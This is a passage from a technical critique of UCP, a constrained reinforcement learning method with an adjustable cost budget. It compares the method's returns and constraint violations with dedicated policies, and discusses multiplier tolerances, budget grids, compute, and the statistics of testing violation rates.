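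At the strictest budget, 0, UCP, which leaves the limit open, had a higher return than the dedicated policy in fifteen of the sixteen Navigation tasks, usually with a slightly higher average cost. The difference was large on some tasks, such as PointGoal1 (20.6 compared with 1.6) and PointCircle1 (50.8 compared with 16.0).

### The same comparison for an average limit

UCP-Mean gained much less from its adjustable budget. The table compares it with its own dedicated version, again at a budget of 25.

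| Task | UCP-Mean: return | Average cost | Dedicated: return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.8 | 21.1 |
| CarGoal2 | 14.6 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 11.7 | 28.3 | 15.9 | 24.2 |
| CarPush2 | 7.0 | 28.5 | 11.9 | 31.4 |
| CarCircle2 | 18.4 | 83.9 | 17.6 | 7.9 |

The adjustable policy had a lower return than the dedicated policies in thirteen of the sixteen Navigation tasks, and in eight of those thirteen it also had a higher average cost. It broke the limit in twelve tasks, while the dedicated policies broke it in seven.

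CarCircle2 is the most extreme case. Costs varied widely between training runs, with margins of error of 42.2 for the adjustable policy and 8.3 for the dedicated one, but the two ranges don't overlap. The problem also appeared at a budget of 5, where the adjustable policy had an average cost of 51.0 and the dedicated one 3.2. Dedicated policies with an average limit can be erratic too. On CarCircle1, those trained for a budget of 15 had an average cost of 37.5, with a margin of error of 53.9, while those trained for a budget of 25 averaged 3.9.

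### Possible causes

Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that the dedicated version of UCP exceeds its budget less often because an agent trained for one budget can estimate values more precisely. This doesn't explain why it uses only 2.9 of its budget of 25. An agent with precise estimates could have used far more without going over, and probably earned more reward.

A more likely reason for the dedicated version's caution is that its multiplier learns from more episodes. A Navigation run has about 3,000 episodes, and in the dedicated version they all update the same multiplier. UCP divides them among 31 multipliers, so each learns from about 97. Because the tolerance is tiny, almost every overshoot pushes a multiplier up, and a multiplier with fewer episodes has fewer chances to rise. This would make UCP less cautious than its dedicated version, which matches the results. It could also help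 explain why UCP-Mean exceeds its limit. The final values of the multipliers would test this explanation, but the published results don't include them.

UCP-Mean also has to infer its starting budget from the stock, which is probably hardest after a large overshoot. On CarCircle2, the cost exceeded 25 in 60% of UCP-Mean's episodes and averaged 128.5 in those episodes. By the end of such an episode the stock is above 100, and the starting budget is hard to infer from a stock that large. Giving the policy the starting budget as a second input might help, but none of the tested variants did this.

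The adjustable agents also have to fit all their behaviours into networks of the same size, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, and they get no extra training steps. Larger networks or longer training might reduce the gap for UCP-Mean.

### How finely to divide the budgets

UCP has 31 multipliers, one for each starting budget on a grid from 0 to 30. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tested coarser grids of 4 and 13 levels over the same range on CarGoal1. Each table cell gives the return, then the average cost.

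| Levels | Spacing | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5 | 23.9, 4.2 | 28.9, 7.1 |
| 13 | 2.5 | 17.9, 1.2 | 25.4, 1.4 | 30.3, 6.1 | 31.7, 11.4 |
| 31 | 1 | 26.2, 1.5 | 30.1, 2.2 | 32.2, 6.4 | 33.3, 11.0 |

The finer grids raised the return at every budget, and most at the strict ones. They add almost no computation, because each extra level is one more number to store and update. The experiment stopped at 31 levels, so an even finer grid might do better.

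The number of levels also determines which starting budgets the agent trains with. With four levels, training episodes start with a budget of 0, 10, 20 or 30, never 5, 15 or 25. The agent encounters a remaining budget of 5 only partway through an episode, for instance after using 5 out of 10. Lack of practice at starting with 5 may therefore explain part of its return of 0.1 at that budget.

It can't explain the result at a budget of 0, which all three grids include. The agent with four levels started a quarter of its episodes there but had a return of only 1.5, while the agent with 31 levels started about 3% there and had a return of 26.2. Small budgets such as 2 or 3 may help an agent progress from loose limits to a limit of zero. The coarse grid may also make the agent too cautious, since each of its four multipliers learns from about 750 episodes instead of 97. Training an agent on all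 31 budgets with only four multipliers would help separate these explanations.

### Letting the multiplier fall

The tolerance also affects how cautious the agent becomes, because without it a multiplier can never fall. The multipliers may rise far above what a competent agent needs early in training, when the agent still makes many mistakes, and without a tolerance they stay there.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared three tolerances on CarGoal1. At a budget of 0, the return was 13.3 with no tolerance, 26.2 with the usual tolerance of 0.000001, and 28.4 with 0.0001. The average cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.5 and then 1.8. The tolerance mattered much less at a budget of 25, where the return ranged from 32.8 to 33.9 and the cost from 10.0 to 11.5. The largest tolerance gave the highest return at all four budgets, but the main experiments used a smaller one.

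It is surprising that such small tolerances matter. The paper's pseudocode changes each multiplier in proportion to the excess minus the tolerance. Under that rule, cancelling a single overshoot of 6 would take six million clean episodes at a tolerance of 0.000001 and 60,000 at 0.0001, both far more than a run contains. The code may use an optimiser that enlarges small steps, as Adam does, and this could explain the effect.

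The tolerance may also distort the comparison with dedicated policies. A dedicated agent has only one multiplier, which responds to every overshoot in the run, so the agent may need a larger tolerance to recover from early mistakes. The experiment varied the tolerance only for the adjustable agent. With a larger tolerance, the dedicated policies might use more of their budget and get a higher return, though they would probably also exceed it more often.

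### Training runs and hours

One UCP run covers every budget from 0 to 30 and takes the same number of steps as a run that trains one dedicated policy. Over 22 tasks, with five runs each, UCP needed 110 runs, while its dedicated version needed 440 to cover four budgets.

Each run of UCP or one of its variants took roughly 12 to 36 hours on an eighth of an A100 GPU, with two CPU cores and 15 GB of memory. At 36 hours per run, training a separate policy for each of the 31 budgets would take 1,116 hours for a single task, or about 46 days if done one after another. The baselines from the OmniSafe library took up to two days per run on four CPU cores without a GPU. The different hardware makes it hard to say which method needs less computation per run.

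But few users need 31 policies. A policy that stays within a limit of 15 also stays within a limit of 20, so a designer can train a few dedicated policies and use the one for the nearest stricter limit. This would reduce the return only slightly on CarGoal1, where the dedicated policies for limits of 15 and 25 had returns of 28.8 and 30.1. The reduction would be larger on CarGoal2, where the returns at limits of 5, 15 and 25 were 2.1, 8.2 and 10.4.

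CCPO needs data at only a few limits, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more computation than Lagrangian methods because it has to solve convex optimisation problems. They also claim that it uses training limits at least twice as efficiently as training a dedicated agent for every limit. But that claim rests on the comparison with blended policies, which shows that CCPO generalises better than blending and doesn't show how close it comes to a policy trained for the limit in question.

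### What stays fixed after training

Moghimi and Ávila Pires write that their method allows adjustments "at no extra training cost" if a sensible range of limits is known beforehand. The range matters because a UCP agent trained on budgets up to 30 has never started an episode with a budget of 100. The user can safely enter 30 instead, but gives up any return that the larger budget would have allowed. On CarGoal2, the return was still rising at the highest budgets tested, from 9.8 at a budget of 15 to 12.5 at 25.

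At a fixed spacing, training on a wider range also leaves fewer episodes for each multiplier. A range of 0 to 300 with a spacing of 1 would need 301 multipliers, and each would learn from about ten episodes in a run of the usual length. A spacing of 10 would bring the number back to 31, but the agent with that spacing performed badly at low budgets on CarGoal1. Placing the levels close together near zero and further apart at higher values might work better.

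The range can also include limits that the agent cannot meet. UCP accepts a budget of 0, but its average cost at that setting was above zero in all sixteen Navigation tasks, and as high as 3.4 on PointButton2.

A user can change the level of the limit, but not the quantity being limited. If the user decides that a robot should keep twice as far from people, the cost signal changes and the critic's predictions no longer apply. UCP also has no setting for the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes or for a 1% cap on the chance of exceeding the limit. The user could lower the budget until the policy happened to meet such a requirement, but UCP would not be optimising for it. Separate budgets for hazards and vases give more control, but the designer still has to choose the categories before training.

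### Testing a new limit

A user can change the limit in a moment, but checking that the policy respects it takes many episodes. To show with 95% confidence that the cost exceeds the new limit in at most 1% of episodes, the user needs about 300 independent episodes without a violation. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no violation in n episodes would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 such episodes.

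A policy must be much safer than the target to pass such a test reliably. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.7% would complete 299 episodes without a violation only about 12% of the time. The user can allow one violation, but the test then needs 473 episodes. UCP, with a violation rate of 9.4% on CarGoal1, would normally have a violation within the first few dozen episodes.

Each limit needs its own test, because the policy may behave differently at each setting. Testing all 31 budgets with 299 episodes each would take 9,269 episodes, about three times as many as training. Dedicated policies need the same tests, so an adjustable policy reduces training but not testing. This may not matter much in a simulator, but 300 five-minute episodes would take 25 hours on a real robot. The user could reduce the work by testing only a few settings and, for any other limit, using the nearest stricter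 setting that was tested. But the policy would then have only a few usable settings, much like a small set of dedicated policies.

A user should still run these tests on the particular agent that will be used, in conditions like those it will face, because a published average can hide differences between agents. The dedicated agents' violation rate of 0.7% on CarGoal1 corresponds to about 35 violations in 5,000 episodes, 1,000 from each of five separately trained agents. If all 35 came from one agent, its rate would be 3.5% and the other four would have no violations.

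### Choosing the budget after seeing the results

An adjustable policy lets the user try several budgets and keep the best. This is useful in practice, but it complicates comparisons with methods that have only one budget. In the Velocity tasks, for example, Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the best of UCP's four budgets after training. With the budget fixed at 25, UCP would have failed two of the six tasks, with average costs of 25.3 for the half-cheetah and 25.6 for the two-legged walker.

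Picking the highest of several noisy scores also overstates performance. If four budgets were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about one standard error too high on average. The bias is probably smaller here, because all four scores come from the same five agents and share some of their errors. Measuring the return at the chosen budget on a separate set of training runs would remove the bias.

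The choice of budget can change how Sauté RL compares with UCP. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires lowered Sauté RL's budget from 25 to 5, its return for the two-legged walker rose from 2,065 to 3,023, close to UCP's 3,057. For the hopper, its return rose from 1,656 to 1,697, with a margin of error of 22. UCP's best return there was 1,593, with a margin of 66, so the two ranges don't overlap. If the budget could also be chosen for Sauté RL, UCP would no longer match every baseline on the Velocity tasks, where a match means that the margins overlap. Training Sauté RL with the second budget took another set of runs, though Sootla and colleagues had already shown that it too can learn a range of budgets in one run.

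In the Navigation tasks, all the methods had a budget of 25, so this problem doesn't arise there.

### Violations during training

An adjustable limit doesn't make training safe. Sootla and colleagues, whose Simmer method adjusts the budget during training, call it "next to impossible" to avoid all violations when an agent learns without a model of its environment. The agent almost certainly has to visit unsafe states to learn that they are unsafe. Learning from recorded data avoids new violations, but the policy then depends on what the data contain.

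Whether one adjustable run causes more harm than dedicated training depends on how many limits the user needs. As a rough illustration, suppose every agent's cost exactly matched its budget in each of 3,000 episodes. UCP's budgets average 15, so its total cost would be 45,000. A single dedicated agent with a budget of 5 would have a total cost of 15,000, so a user who needed only that limit would triple the total cost by training with UCP instead. Four dedicated agents with budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 would have a total cost of 135,000, three times as much as UCP. Real agents exceed their budgets early in training, and this would happen again for each dedicated agent.

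The order of the budgets may also matter. Simmer starts with a strict budget, while UCP draws from the full range even at the start, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous. UCP could instead start with a narrow range of strict budgets and widen it as the agent improves. This might reduce early violations, but it would delay the practice at looser budgets that seems to help UCP learn its tasks.
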